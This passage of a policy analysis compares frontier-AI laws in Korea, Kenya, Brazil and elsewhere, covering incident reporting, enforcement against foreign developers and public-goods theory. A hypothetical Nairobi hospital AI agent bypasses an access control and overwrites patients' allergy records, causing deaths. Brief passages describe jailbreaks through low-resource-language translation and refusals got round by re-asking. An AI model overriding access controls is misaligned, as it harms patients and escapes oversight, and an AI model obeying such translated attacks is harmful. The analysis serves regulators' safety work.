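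Korea borrowed the idea of a special class for powerful models but made the class much smaller than the EU's. Under the decree, a model falls into the class only if its training used at least 10^26 operations, it is state of the art, and its potential effects are severe enough. In the EU, 10^25 operations are normally enough.

Suppose a Korean company trains a model with 5 × 10^25 operations, five times the EU's threshold. If the company offers the model in Europe, it must meet the systemic-risk duties unless it persuades the Commission that the model is an exception. In Korea, the same model has only half the required computation, so it falls outside the class however dangerous it is. A model above 10^26 also falls outside the Korean class if it fails either of the other conditions.

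The Korean threshold matches California's and the one in President Biden's 2023 order. A shared round number is weak evidence of borrowing on its own, but Korean officials certainly knew of the American figure. They also had an obvious domestic reason to prefer it, since published estimates suggested that no company based in Korea had trained a model that large. The higher threshold lets Korea regulate the largest foreign models while its own companies catch up.

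Korea's change to the foreign rule looks more like competition than learning. When the National Assembly voted, the EU's duties for general-purpose models were seven months from taking effect, and California's governor had just vetoed SB 1047. By the time of the decree, the EU duties had applied for five months, but the Commission could not yet enforce them. Korea changed the rule to protect an industry, and it needed no evidence about whether 10^25 or 10^26 was the better threshold for safety to do so.

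Korea did build some capacity. It opened an AI safety institute in November 2024, a month before the vote, and its science ministry is large enough to take on the new duties. The government is still working on the rules. In the summer of 2026 it was consulting on a notice for companies above the compute threshold. Schwab and colleagues think the notice may partly make up for the Act's lack of an incident reporting channel.

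### South Africa's withdrawn draft

South Africa has no AI bill to compare with these. The communications minister, Solly Malatsi, withdrew its Draft National AI Policy at the public comment stage in April 2026. According to South African press reports, the draft cited academic articles that did not exist, apparently invented by an AI tool.

The false references are unusually direct evidence of how the policy's drafters used research, because they can't have learned from articles that don't exist. But they are clearer evidence of haste than of motive, since an official who sincerely wanted to learn could also have trusted a chatbot and failed to check. The withdrawal is mildly encouraging, because somebody outside the ministry read the references.

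### The cases against the tests

| Case | Main foreign source | Results to learn from | Main local changes | Consultation | Money and staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kenya | EU AI Act | None for the main duties | Jobs, agriculture, use of faces and voices | Public comments after first reading | New office, no sum named |
| Nigeria | A failed British bill, among others | None | Duties scaled to a company's capacity | Public hearing | Existing agency, no sum in the AI chapter |
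| Brazil | The EU's draft Act | None abroad, some at home | Systemic risk defined by rights, payment for authors | Commission of jurists and hearings | Existing authority would coordinate |
| Chile | EU AI Act | None | Few, according to an expert | Hearings with broad opposition | Nothing until the bill passes |
| South Korea | EU categories, probably an American threshold | None | Narrower class of powerful models | Nineteen bills merged into one | Ministry and safety institute in place |

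None of the five governments could have learned from the results of the foreign rule it followed or consulted an official who had spent years enforcing it. The remaining tests still help distinguish careful from careless borrowing, and Brazil and South Korea do best on them. Both changed the foreign text in ways that suit domestic conditions and can rely on institutions that already have staff.

Careful borrowing is not necessarily good for frontier safety. Korea's changes removed models from the rule, and Brazil's changes shifted its focus from catastrophic abilities to fundamental rights. A close copy of the EU's chapter on general-purpose models would have covered frontier risk better, though it would have looked more like mimicry.

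### Why states with small AI industries draft strict rules

Kenya, Nigeria and Brazil are in the lower half of the composite score that Schwab and colleagues use to compare jurisdictions. Yet they have drafted more demanding duties than places with more developed AI industries, which mostly prefer voluntary rules. Schwab and colleagues ask whether jurisdictions with less developed AI industries tend to write more ambitious rules, but leave the answer to later research.

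The pattern is weaker than it looks. The score also counts defence, natural resources and diplomacy, so it is a poor measure of an AI industry. Peru and South Africa have no frontier developers either, and neither has drafted anything comparable. Among laws in force, the pattern even reverses. The EU and South Korea are the only jurisdictions in the sample with binding duties of this kind on developers, and both have companies that train large models. The four drafts still need an explanation.

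Mimicry explains the structure of the Kenyan and Chilean bills well, but their strictness less well. When Nyamu published her bill, Japan, Singapore and Britain were relying mostly on voluntary rules for AI developers, and the EU was trying to delay some of its AI rules. A government that wanted to look modern could have published a set of principles instead. Mimicry also doesn't easily explain why drafters who admired the EU Act left out its chapter on the most advanced models.

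Another possibility is that countries with no frontier developers may adopt strict rules because no local company has to pay to comply. If this were the main reason, the duties should fall on foreign developers and spare local businesses. Korea's high threshold has roughly this effect, but Kenya's bill would bind every Kenyan hospital, bank or farm advice service that deploys a high-risk system. An opinion article in The Standard, *Kenya's Artificial Intelligence Bill should encourage innovation, not suffocate it*, raises the concern that a student's small coding project could fall under rules meant for billion-dollar companies. Chilean companies opposed their government's text, so they evidently expected costs too. Nigeria's bill fits the explanation somewhat better because its duties are lighter for companies with less capacity.

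Exposure to harm explains some of the bills' provisions. Kenya's clauses on jobs and stolen likenesses respond to problems that Kenyans already have or can see coming. Countries that import AI may also feel less able to rely on developers to fix such problems. But deepfakes and job losses worry voters in Japan and Britain too, and they don't explain duties aimed at catastrophic risk, which are mostly absent from the four bills.

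The simplest explanation is that bills are stricter than laws. Comparing Kenya's draft with Japan's guidelines means comparing one senator's proposal with what a government has agreed to do. Rich countries also have strict drafts that have not become law, such as Holmes's bill and Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, which lapsed in January 2025. Vietnam's first draft contained the EU's duties for frontier models, but the version that passed three months later did not. If drafts often lose their toughest clauses before a vote, countries that haven't voted yet will tend to look stricter than those that have.

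This explanation fits the four bills well, especially Chile's. Brazil's is a partial exception because it survived a vote in one chamber with its duties for general-purpose systems intact. But the explanation covers only why the drafts are still strict, not why anyone wrote them that way. Mimicry, exposure to harm and convenience could all have played a part, and the published texts aren't enough to distinguish between them. That would take drafting notes, early versions, or interviews with the people who chose the clauses.

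The next year should at least show whether the strictness lasts. Nigeria's current National Assembly ends in June 2027 and Kenya's parliament ends with the general election that August. Bills that have not passed by then will normally lapse. If either country enacts its bill with the duties on providers intact, it will be much harder to argue that the pattern appears only because drafts are being compared with laws.

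## Enforcing a rule against a developer abroad

Kenya's AI bill will probably not become law as Senator Nyamu wrote it. *Senate Committee Rejects AI Bill, Sending It Back to the Drawing Board* (Ngugi, 2026) reports that the Senate's technology committee rejected the bill in October because it considered the penalties too harsh and the rules too heavy for a young industry. In December, *Kenyan Senate Committee Recommends Shelving AI Bill in Favour of National Policy* (Whitehead, 2026) confirmed that the committee does not want the Senate to proceed with it. The bill is still worth applying to an example because it would have created one of the few AI regulators anywhere with enforcement powers, and lawyers have analysed its text clause by clause.

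### An incident in Nairobi

Suppose a private hospital in Nairobi uses an AI agent to keep patient records and order medicines. A Nairobi software company sells the agent under its own name, but it runs on a frontier model hosted abroad by an American developer with no office in Kenya. While clearing a backlog, the agent bypasses an access control that blocks it and overwrites the allergy records of several hundred patients. Two of them die after nurses give them drugs they were allergic to. A month earlier, the developer's testers had seen the model bypass similar controls.

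The law firm Oraro has published the bill's clauses with comments. Under clause 2, the hospital is a deployer, because it uses the system under its own authority, and the software company is a provider. Health care is in the high-risk class, so both had to assess the risks before the agent went into use. Both had to keep records of the training datasets for five years, but neither could, because only the American developer has them.

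It is less clear whether the developer itself would have duties under the bill. Latif (2026), in *The Artificial Intelligence Bill 2026*, concludes that it would have none, because the bill has no provision on the models that Kenyan products are built on. Bowmans, another law firm, takes the broader view in its briefing *Kenya* (2026) that the bill would apply to any business operating AI systems in Kenya.

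The definition of a provider partly supports each of them. It covers anyone who develops an AI system and places it on the market under their own name, and it does not mention a Kenyan address. A developer that sold its own chatbot to Kenyans would probably count as a provider. But in the hospital's case the developer supplied one component of somebody else's product, so Latif has the better argument.

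### Who has to report

The bill itself does not require anyone to report the deaths. Its closest requirement is an annual compliance report, which the provider of a high-risk system sends to the AI Commissioner. If the software company sent its report the week before the incident, the next one would not be due for almost a year. Whether that report must mention the deaths depends on regulations that have not been written. The Commissioner can also investigate complaints, so a patient's family might alert the Commissioner sooner, but only if they learn that an AI system changed the records.

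A provider that skips the annual report faces a fine of up to 1 million shillings (about $8,000), six months in prison, or both. Even these penalties are open to challenge, because they apply to offences "under section 34" and the offences are in section 35. A defence lawyer would certainly raise the error, though a court might well overlook it.

If a model above the threshold in California's SB 53 caused two deaths in Nairobi, they would probably count as a critical safety incident, which the developer must report to the state within 15 days. California could therefore learn of the deaths before Kenya does. The report would be exempt from public records requests, so Kenyan officials might never see it.

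Schwab and colleagues divide a reporting duty into four elements: an addressee who receives the report, a trigger that starts the duty, a period within which the report is due, and a consequence for staying silent. Four examples show how often one is missing:

| | Kenya's bill | EU rules for the most capable models | Rules for Brazil's courts | South Korea's guidelines for financial firms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
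| **Addressee** | AI Commissioner | European AI Office | Another public body | Financial supervisor |
| **Trigger** | None, since the report is annual | A serious incident | An adverse event involving generative AI | An incident that could threaten the financial system, or the fear of one |
| **Period** | Once a year | "Without undue delay" | 72 hours | "Immediately" |
| **Consequence** | Small fine or prison | Large fine | Corrective orders | None |

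Schwab and colleagues found 27 reporting provisions in the twenty jurisdictions they studied, and only three state both a period and a consequence. Two of these are in the EU AI Act as amended this year, and the third is for Brazil's courts. Nineteen of the 27 state no consequence, and only six set a deadline in hours or days.

Schwab and colleagues go too far when they argue that nobody can breach a duty with no stated period. Judges regularly interpret phrases like "without undue delay", and a developer that kept quiet for six months would have trouble persuading one that it had reported in time. A fixed deadline matters more to a regulator with two lawyers than to the European Commission, because it lets the regulator prove a breach from the dates alone.

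India has deliberately avoided threatening penalties. Its AI guidelines propose a national incident database in which reports carry no such threat, and a committee of its central bank recommended a "tolerant, good-faith approach" to financial firms that disclose problems. This might well encourage a hospital that fears blame to report more, but it seems less likely to persuade a foreign developer whose own tests had predicted the accident.

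Another weakness of all 27 provisions is that each has a single organisation report on its own model, service or institution. If the same agent had also overwritten records in Kampala and Lima, each hospital would know about its own case and only the developer could connect the three cases. Schwab and colleagues found no public body in their sample whose job is to compare reports across models and users.

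*Kenya's Artificial Intelligence Bill, 2026* (Onyango, 2026) compares the bill with nine global standards and finds strong alignment. Despite this alignment, the bill can evidently still leave the regulator to learn about two deaths from the newspapers.

### Reaching a company with no office

Once the Commissioner does find out, the bill lets the Commissioner inspect premises, demand records, summon witnesses and issue orders. These powers work on the hospital and the software company, but the American developer has no premises in Kenya to inspect and could ignore a summons. According to the Parliament of Kenya's *Bill Digest* (2026), directors who knew about an offence and did too little to prevent it would also be guilty. That might worry directors in Nairobi more than those in San Francisco, who could stay away from Kenya.

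The Commissioner's most useful power is probably to order the hospital to stop using the agent. This would protect the hospital's other patients, but the hospital would lose whatever work the agent was doing well, and the developer could still sell the same model to other hospitals.

#### A local representative

The cheapest addition to the bill would be to require foreign developers to name a representative in Kenya on whom the regulator can serve orders. This would cost the state almost nothing to administer. The EU requires foreign providers of general-purpose models to name a local representative, and South Korea requires the same of large foreign AI companies. However, a developer with little revenue in Kenya might stop selling there rather than comply.

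Latif thinks Kenya has the legal basis for such a duty, because a state can claim authority over conduct abroad that has effects at home. Kenya did so in 2020 with a tax on foreign digital companies that had no presence in the country, and has since replaced it with another tax on the same principle. A state like Kenya can therefore tax frontier developers. But a safety regulator can't estimate what is in a developer's test reports the way a tax authority can estimate its Kenyan sales from payment records.

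Latif would require foreign developers to register, supply technical documentation and submit to assessments if Kenyans use their models in high-risk settings, but concedes that Kenya, unlike the EU, is too small a market to insist on this alone.

#### Fines and damages

The bill's highest fine, 5 million shillings, is very small for a frontier developer. A company with annual revenue of $500 million, the level at which California's heaviest duties begin, earns that much in about 42 minutes. Ngugi mentions fines based on a percentage of turnover, but the clauses that Oraro published contain none. Later regulations could introduce administrative fines. Even a bigger fine would be hard to collect, since American courts generally refuse to enforce other countries' penalties.

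Damages are more promising because many American states, including California, recognise foreign judgments that award compensation if the foreign court had jurisdiction and the procedure was fair. Kenyan judges have been willing to hear cases against foreign technology companies. In September 2024 the Court of Appeal ruled that content moderators could sue Meta in Kenya, despite Meta's argument that it had no presence there.

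The families of the two patients could probably sue for negligence already, but they would struggle to prove it without the developer's test results. Latif proposes a specific right to sue under which, in high-risk cases, the company would have to prove it was not at fault. If this right also covered the developers of underlying models, it would threaten an American company more than anything now in the bill does. It would cost the state little, but the families would have to pay legal fees and wait years.

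#### Blocking

The bill contains no power to block a foreign service, but other governments have used such a power. Brazil's Supreme Court blocked the social network X in August 2024 after the company failed to name a legal representative. X returned in October after naming a representative and paying fines of about 28 million reais (roughly $5 million). Nigeria blocked Twitter in June 2021 and lifted the ban seven months later, after the company, according to the government, agreed to register locally, appoint a representative and pay tax. A West African regional court later ruled the ban unlawful.

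Both countries are much bigger markets than Kenya, and both blocked a social network, which people can do without for a while. Blocking a frontier model would switch off every Kenyan product built on it, quite possibly including the hospital's patient records, so a developer might not take the threat seriously. The threat is more credible against a consumer chatbot with several rivals, though users can get round a block with a virtual private network.

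#### Government purchasing

A government can also refuse to buy products built on a foreign developer's models, which requires no authority over the developer. This refusal would not apply to private hospitals, and public hospitals might have to pay more or accept a weaker model.

A purchasing condition is milder than a ban and probably more useful. A contract can name the official who receives incident reports, define an incident, set a deadline and let the ministry withhold payment if the supplier doesn't report. That supplies all four elements without an act of parliament. Japan's 2026 guideline on buying generative AI comes close to this on testing, since it requires suppliers to pass checks before a system goes into use and again after a major update to the model. In Nairobi, the weak point would be the software company, which can promise the ministry only what the American developer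 has promised the company. A small customer usually has to accept the developer's standard terms.

### Why older regulators get more compliance

Most of the 144 public bodies that Schwab and colleagues identified existed before they took on a role in AI. The largest groups are ministries (53) and sector regulators (33). Only nine are dedicated AI regulators, and five of those have no enforcement powers. Of the 31 bodies that governments created specifically for AI, four have enforcement powers: the European AI Office, two bodies in the United Arab Emirates, and Kenya's Commissioner. The Commissioner exists only in the bill and would drop off this list if the Senate follows its committee.

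None of the national evaluation institutes has enforcement powers. Britain's AI Security Institute tests only the frontier models that companies choose to submit, and it can't make a developer change one. If Kenya used its place in the international network to ask the British institute about the hospital's agent, the institute might, with the developer's cooperation, reproduce and explain the fault, but nobody would have to fix it.

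Schwab and colleagues see this as a gap in the institutes' mandates. But developers may give the institutes better access because a bad result doesn't lead to a fine, so giving the testers enforcement powers could make the tests worse. It would be enough for another body to have a duty to act on the findings, but outside the EU there is mostly no such body.

Older regulators already have power over the firms they license, which no AI agency can acquire quickly. Suppose the same agent had been working in a Kenyan bank. The Central Bank of Kenya licenses the bank, already receives its reports and could cause it serious trouble if the bank ignored a letter about AI. The central bank of the United Arab Emirates has issued AI guidance that is formally soft law, but a bank that disregards it risks its licence. Schwab and colleagues counted 55 recommendations backed by a regulator's enforcement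 powers, and 15 of these are in just four documents for financial firms.

Courts and public buyers have the same kind of leverage over people they already deal with. Brazil's National Council of Justice could write a complete reporting duty for courts' use of AI because it already governs the courts. Japanese suppliers follow the purchasing guideline because they want public contracts.

In each case the regulator acts on the model's users, which affects the developer only through its customers. Losing one Kenyan bank's subscription makes no difference to an American developer. The pressure could become substantial if financial supervisors in many countries asked their banks the same questions about the same model, which is roughly how the Basel rules came to matter to banks outside the Basel Committee's member countries.

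#### What the older rules miss

When a regulator borrows a duty from an older field, the duty still applies only under the conditions set for that field. Under Kenya's Data Protection Act, an organisation must notify the data commissioner within 72 hours if an unauthorised person has accessed or acquired personal data and there is a real risk of harm. At the hospital, the hospital's own agent changed the data and no outsider took any, so the hospital could argue that it had nothing to notify, even though two people had died. Schwab and colleagues point out more generally that an AI failure, however serious, may fall under no existing duty if it involves no data breach, service outage or suspicious transaction.

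Two governments have found a simple fix by adding AI-related incidents to existing reporting systems. Israel's anti-money-laundering authority tells firms to file a report when the use of generative AI or deepfakes makes them suspicious, and India's computer emergency agency lists AI-assisted attacks among the events that organisations must report within six hours. A Kenyan health regulator could similarly ask hospitals to report any serious injury in which an automated system altered a record or a dose.

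Kenya's bill would make little use of existing regulators. The Commissioner may delegate powers to them, but Latif points out that the bill has no procedure for settling conflicts between the Commissioner and, for example, the Central Bank. The advisory committee has no seat for a financial regulator, although finance uses more AI than any other part of the Kenyan economy.

### Staff, money and access to models

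Schwab and colleagues recorded what powers each body has, but not whether it has the people or money to use them. The figures that governments have published differ enormously:

| Body or programme | Resources |
|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | About £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff (2025) |
| European AI Office | More than 125 staff (2025), with 36 in the evaluation unit by August 2026 |
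| Brazil's data protection authority | 200 new specialist posts, created in September 2025 |
| India's national AI programme | About 205 million rupees ($2.4 million) over five years for "safe and trusted AI" |
| Kenya's proposed AI Commissioner | No sum in the bill |

The British institute spends as much in about ten days as India has allocated for five years. India's allocation is 0.2 percent of a programme that mostly pays for computing power and start-ups, so it reflects the country's priorities as well as its poverty. Brazil's posts are for data protection in general, and the authority still has to fill them.

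Latif calls the Kenyan arrangements "entirely inadequate" and notes that the Central Bank, which does comparable technical work in one sector, has a budget of billions of shillings. Latif proposes guaranteeing the office a fixed share of the ICT sector's revenue. The drafters seem to have adapted the funding clauses from the Data Protection Act without much care, since one clause still refers to "the Data Commissioner".

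Hiring could be harder than funding. The Commissioner would need ten years' experience in a relevant field and ten years managing institutions, which rules out most people who have worked on frontier models. Staff would earn public-service pay, and companies can offer the same engineers much more.

Comparing budgets exaggerates the problem somewhat, because the British institute does original research and a Kenyan regulator would not have to. To investigate the hospital's agent, the regulator would first need the hospital's logs. It could demand them under the bill, and a competent engineer could read them in a few days. It would then try to reproduce the fault by buying access to the model like any other customer, perhaps for a few hundred dollars. A very small office could do this part of the work.

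The third step is to find out what the developer knew, which even a skilled regulator cannot do without access. The evidence is in the developer's internal test reports. It may also be in versions of the model that the developer has since replaced, so the regulator would have to get a preservation order within days. Specialists have trouble getting access too. According to Schwab and colleagues, independent evaluators told researchers that developers grant it inconsistently and for days at a time, not weeks. Even the European AI Office, which can demand access by law, buys some of its expertise. METR, an American non-profit that evaluates frontier models, has a contract to help the office assess the risk of losing control of a model.

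### Pooling and reliance

Medicines regulators in poor countries have faced this problem for decades, since few of them can examine every new drug. They have responded by pooling their experts and relying on the work of bigger agencies.

The East African Community, to which Kenya belongs, already runs joint assessments of medicines. A joint AI office could share a dozen engineers among the community's eight member states. It would also have more leverage than Kenya alone, because a developer that refused to cooperate would risk its business in all eight. But new regional bodies are slow to set up. The African Union adopted the treaty for the African Medicines Agency in February 2019, and the agency appointed its first director-general in June 2025. Developers would release several generations of frontier models in that time. A shared team that lends its engineers to national regulators would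 be quicker to set up than a new regulator, since each state would keep using its own legal powers.

The World Health Organization defines reliance as a regulator giving significant weight to another's assessment while remaining responsible for its own decision. Reliance should suit frontier models in one respect, because people in Nairobi usually use the same model as people in Berlin. If European testers find that the model helps with biological weapons, there is no point in Kenya repeating the test.

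AI differs from medicines in two ways that make reliance harder. First, the EU publishes its assessment of each medicine it approves, while developers send their full safety reports to the AI Office in confidence. The standard summary Christoph proposes would help with this. Second, a model's behaviour depends on the language people use and on what they connect it to. In 2023, researchers at Brown University got past GPT-4's refusals 79 percent of the time by translating harmful requests into languages with little training data, such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. Newer models may well do better, but a European test in English and French is weak evidence about requests in Swahili. A Kenyan office could leave the weapons tests to others and focus on testing local languages and products.

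#### Sending the evidence to Brussels

Kenya could also rely on EU enforcement for the consequence that its own law lacks. Schwab and colleagues describe a proposal by Iradukunda under which a state keeps its own database of serious incidents, sorted by the harm categories in the EU's Code of Practice, and shares it with the EU's AI Office. The Office can then use its enforcement powers against the developer.

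In the hospital's case, a Kenyan official would send the logs to Brussels, and the AI Office would ask the developer for the test results from the month before. The hospital would probably benefit if the developer then retrained the model, but not if it just switched on a filter in Europe.

This is the cheapest remedy and could start soonest, but it has practical obstacles. Kenya promised an incident reporting channel in its national strategy but has not yet set one up, so there is no database to share. The bill would also forbid the Commissioner's staff from disclosing any information they obtain unless they have lawful authority. Oraro warns that a ban this broad could prevent the Commissioner's office from publishing even its annual reports. Hospital logs also contain health data, and Kenyan law restricts sending that abroad. The AI Office has a small evaluation unit and a duty to protect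 Europeans. In November the Commission asked developers where incidents had affected the EU, which suggests that the AI Office might delay looking into two deaths in Nairobi.

#### Starting with a narrow rule

Latif would add duties for foreign developers, a right to sue and a public register of government AI systems, among other things. The Senate committee wants to scale the bill back because it considers the requirements too demanding. Latif is right that the bill misses the companies that matter most, but adding everything at once would increase the risk of giving institutions more work than they yet have the capacity to do.

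A much shorter law could deal with both complaints. It might require hospitals, banks and utilities to tell their existing regulator within 72 hours when an AI system may have contributed to a death or a serious disruption. The company that built the model would have to name a representative and hand over relevant test results on request. A Kenyan deployer that hid an incident would answer to the regulator that licenses it, and a developer that refused to cooperate would lose access to government contracts. Start-ups outside these sectors would have no new duties. The law would not prevent the first accident, and a determined developer could still refuse to cooperate, but the regulator would learn of reported incidents within three days and would need only a few people to handle the reports.

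#### Who sets the agenda

Schwab and colleagues, again drawing on Iradukunda, object that in all cooperation of this kind, the partner with more resources chooses what to investigate and how. If Kenya depends on the AI Office, European officials will decide which incidents deserve attention. Kenyan concerns, such as unfair mobile loans or safeguards that fail in Swahili, could remain low priorities. Kenya would also depend on the EU's political will, and the EU has already delayed parts of its own law.

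The objection is strongest for harms that Europeans don't share. It is weaker for the most severe risks, because a pathogen made with a chatbot's help threatens Berlin as much as Nairobi, and European testers have every reason to look for it. Kenya also wouldn't gain control of the agenda by refusing to rely on them, since a regulator with no access to the model can't investigate anything the developer wants to hide.

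In return, Kenya can offer incident data from hospitals and lenders that European officials can't collect themselves, and people who can test a model in Swahili. It could make this help conditional on receiving the developers' test summaries and on having some of its own questions included in the joint tests. These terms are easier to negotiate before Kenya starts sharing the data.

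## What the spread of rules does for global coverage

A frontier AI law in Kenya could protect Kenyans, people everywhere or nobody, depending on the danger it addresses. One strict regulator can reduce some dangers for the whole world, while others remain until every state deals with them. Economists study this difference in the theory of public goods, which are benefits, such as clean air, that everyone can enjoy and that one person's use doesn't diminish.

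### Three ways of combining efforts

Economists traditionally assumed that the amount of a public good was the sum of what each member of a community contributed. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, described two other possibilities. Sometimes the smallest contribution decides the result, as the weakest link does in a chain, and sometimes only the largest one matters. If x₁ to xₙ are the members' efforts and X is the amount of the good that everyone gets, the three rules are:

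sum: X = x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ

weakest link: X = min(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ)

best shot: X = max(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ)

Suppose three states make efforts of 2, 5 and 9. Everyone gets protection of 16 under the sum rule, 2 under the weakest-link rule and 9 under the best-shot rule. If the first state doubles its effort to 4, protection rises slightly to 18 under the sum rule, doubles to 4 under the weakest-link rule and stays at 9 under the best-shot rule.

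The economist Scott Barrett (2007) used the same three categories to explain when states cooperate. *Why Cooperate?* (Anomaly 2009), a review of Barrett's book, gives some of the examples. One country could build a system to divert an asteroid and protect everyone. Eradicating polio requires every country to succeed, because the disease can spread again from any that fails. Slowing climate change requires action by most of the large emitters, but a small emitter like Monaco makes no real difference.

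The rule also affects how hard each member tries. Hirshleifer found that communities come much closer to supplying enough of a good under the weakest-link rule than under the sum rule, and fall further short under the best-shot rule. A member who neglects a weakest-link good suffers the full consequences along with everyone else, while each member can hope that somebody else will supply a best-shot good.

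This is reassuring only if the weakest member is able to do more. A country without a working health service can't eradicate polio, however much it wants to. Anomaly explains that weakest-link goods therefore give every country a reason to help others develop.

### Counting states and counting developers

Suppose the world has ten states and five frontier developers. Four developers are in one state, the fifth is in another, and the other eight states import their AI. In the first case, all eight importers pass frontier AI laws. They are small markets, so their laws bind only the local hospitals and banks that use the models. In the second case, only the state with four developers passes a law that requires developers to test models for dangerous capabilities before release, and hospitals to report accidents.

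| | Eight importers pass laws | The main host passes a law |
|---|---|---|
| **States with a frontier AI law** | 8 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| **Developers with a binding duty to test** | 0 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| **States where hospitals must report AI accidents** | 8 of 10 | 1 of 10 |

A map of AI laws would look nearly complete in the first case, even though no developer has to test anything. It would look almost empty in the second, where one law covers most developers. The second case protects better against dangers that arise in training, but the first handles hospital accidents better because eight regulators hear about them.

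Counting developers can also be misleading. If the fifth developer keeps its model on its own servers and has few customers, testing the other four developers' models is close to full coverage. But if the fifth developer publishes its model for anyone to download, a criminal can use that model, and the tests on the other four protect people much less.

Eleven of the twenty jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues studied have at least one provision in each of the four areas, but only five have more than one in every area. Of the twenty, only the EU legally requires developers to evaluate their models. But the large American developers all sell in Europe, and most also fall under California's law. These two sets of rules therefore reach a large share of the world's frontier developers, and a law in another small market would hardly increase that share.

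### Which dangers need a rule everywhere

| Danger | Whose effort decides the result | Where a rule could work |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous abilities in a closed model | The strictest regulator with power over the developer | The developer's home state or largest markets |
| Dangerous abilities in a downloadable model | The least careful developer | The same places, but only before release |
| Misuse of large computing centres | The least careful host | Every state with a large centre |
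| Local fraud and accidents | Mostly each state for itself | Wherever people use the model |
| Weak safeguards in some languages | The weakest language | Local testing, with repairs by the developer |

#### Closed models

A closed model stays on servers its developer controls. If one regulator makes the developer remove a dangerous ability in training, everyone who uses the same model benefits. Test results can also help every state. In July the British and American evaluation institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, jointly tested the hacking abilities of Kimi K3, a Chinese model. They published their findings in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which any government can read.

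The best-shot rule applies to each model separately. Across developers, the weakest link matters more, because an attacker needs only one careless company. But very few companies build frontier models, and none of them is in Kenya.

Hirshleifer's result suggests that states will neglect this kind of protection. The United States could make people everywhere safer by regulating its own developers, but American companies would bear most of the cost. The country still has a selfish reason to regulate them, since a pathogen made with a chatbot's help would reach Americans too.

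#### Models that anyone can download

When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone with suitable computers can run the model and change it. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) compared open-weight models with closed ones on a general index of ability. On 3 December the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched a level that a publicly available closed model had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Raschka notes that companies may have reached these scores earlier with private models, so the gap to their best work could be larger.

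Open-weight models seem to be further behind at hacking. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the gap at four to seven months in July, down from six to ten for most of 2025. On 70 short hacking tasks, the Chinese model GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, it got as far as a closed model released almost seven months earlier. The simulated network had no active defenders, so a real attack would be harder.

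In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the gap in hacking ability at six to seven months. This doesn't show that the gap has grown since July, because the two organisations used different tests.

A model that is six months behind can still do a lot of damage. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3, the successor to the model AISI tested, could turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update, for roughly $1,000 each. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* describes a separate evaluation in which GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking or hazardous biology tasks it received. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused one of AISI's tasks, but the testers got round this by asking again.

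Once a developer has published a model's weights, no government can recall the copies, so a rule has to apply before release. Only the developer's home government, or one whose market the developer badly wants, can impose such a rule effectively.

Once an open-weight model is released, every state needs its own defences. AISI regards the lag between closed and open-weight models as time for defenders to prepare. A bank in London can spend those months using the latest closed model to find and fix weaknesses in its systems. A county hospital in Kenya may have nobody who can do that, so the lag helps it much less. Better software updates would help the hospital more than a law requiring a Chinese developer to assess systemic risk.

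#### Computing centres abroad

Almost half of the world's data centres are in the United States, according to a 2025 figure cited by Okolo and Raji. This count is a poor guide to frontier AI because it gives a small bank's data centre the same weight as a site that can train a frontier model. Several very large projects are in states with no frontier developer. In May 2025, OpenAI and its partners announced a one-gigawatt computing cluster in Abu Dhabi. That October, Google promised $15 billion over five years for an AI centre in Visakhapatnam, India. In 2024, Microsoft and the Emirati company G42 announced plans for a geothermal data centre in Kenya, starting at 100 megawatts.

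A state that hosts a data center has power over the operator that it lacks over a foreign developer, because the operator needs its land, electricity and permits. The state could require the operator to check who rents large amounts of computing power and to protect stored models from theft. The home state's law may still cover an American developer that uses the data center, but not necessarily a customer from a third country that rents the same machines.

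A customer that one host turns away can try another, so the least strict host limits how well the rule works. States competing for investment also have a reason to ask few questions. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) warns of "regulatory flight", in which developers move their work to places with lighter rules. But only states that host large computing centres can create this gap, so most states don't need this rule yet.

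#### Local fraud and accidents

Blomquist and colleagues suggest that a weakest-link approach would give priority to basic safety capabilities and monitoring wherever people develop or deploy AI, which means nearly every country. That is a good aim, but the weakest-link argument for it doesn't fit most everyday harms. If an AI agent overwrites a Nairobi hospital's records, patients in Berlin are in no danger. Kenya gets most of the benefit from preventing the accident, so it doesn't need to wait for other states.

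Some local misuse crosses borders. Scam centres in Cambodia and Myanmar have defrauded people on several continents, and AI translation helps them find victims. One government that tolerates them can harm people in many countries, much as lax banking rules help money launderers. Police action would usually help more than a duty on frontier developers, who can't supervise a downloaded model.

#### Safeguards in less-used languages

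In 2025, nine members of the international evaluation network, including Kenya, tested two open-weight models in ten languages, among them Swahili, Telugu and Farsi. Singapore led the exercise. The testers used more than 6,000 newly translated prompts on subjects such as privacy and violent crime, some of them designed to bypass the models' safeguards. The safeguards varied in strength between languages and types of harm. The AI model that graded the answers also varied in reliability, so a developer that automates all its testing could miss failures that a native speaker would notice.

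Both models are now well behind the frontier, so the results are weak evidence about the newest ones. But the problem may affect people far from Kenya. An attacker in Berlin can translate a dangerous request into Swahili and translate the answer back, as the Brown University researchers did with Zulu in 2023. Determined attackers therefore only have to get past a model's safeguards in its weakest language.

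The developer can repair such a weakness without a Kenyan law, because it can retrain a closed model once for all its users. But finding the weakness takes people who know the language, such as Kenya's testers.

### What states without a frontier developer should do

#### Concentrating on deployment

In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, Leicht argues that trying to control foreign developers is harmful as well as unlikely to work. In his view, laws like the GDPR succeeded abroad partly because few politicians were paying attention when officials wrote them, whereas now a developer that dislikes an EU demand can get the US government to intervene. A government that uses its influence on frontier rules has less left for building defences against misuse and an economy that can cope when revenue moves from local workers to American AI companies.

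In *The Race Worth Winning*, Leicht and Ball (2026) describe adapting frontier AI to government and the economy as a race in which states that build no frontier models can compete. Leicht predicted in an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that most countries without frontier models will by default get all of the risks and few of the benefits.

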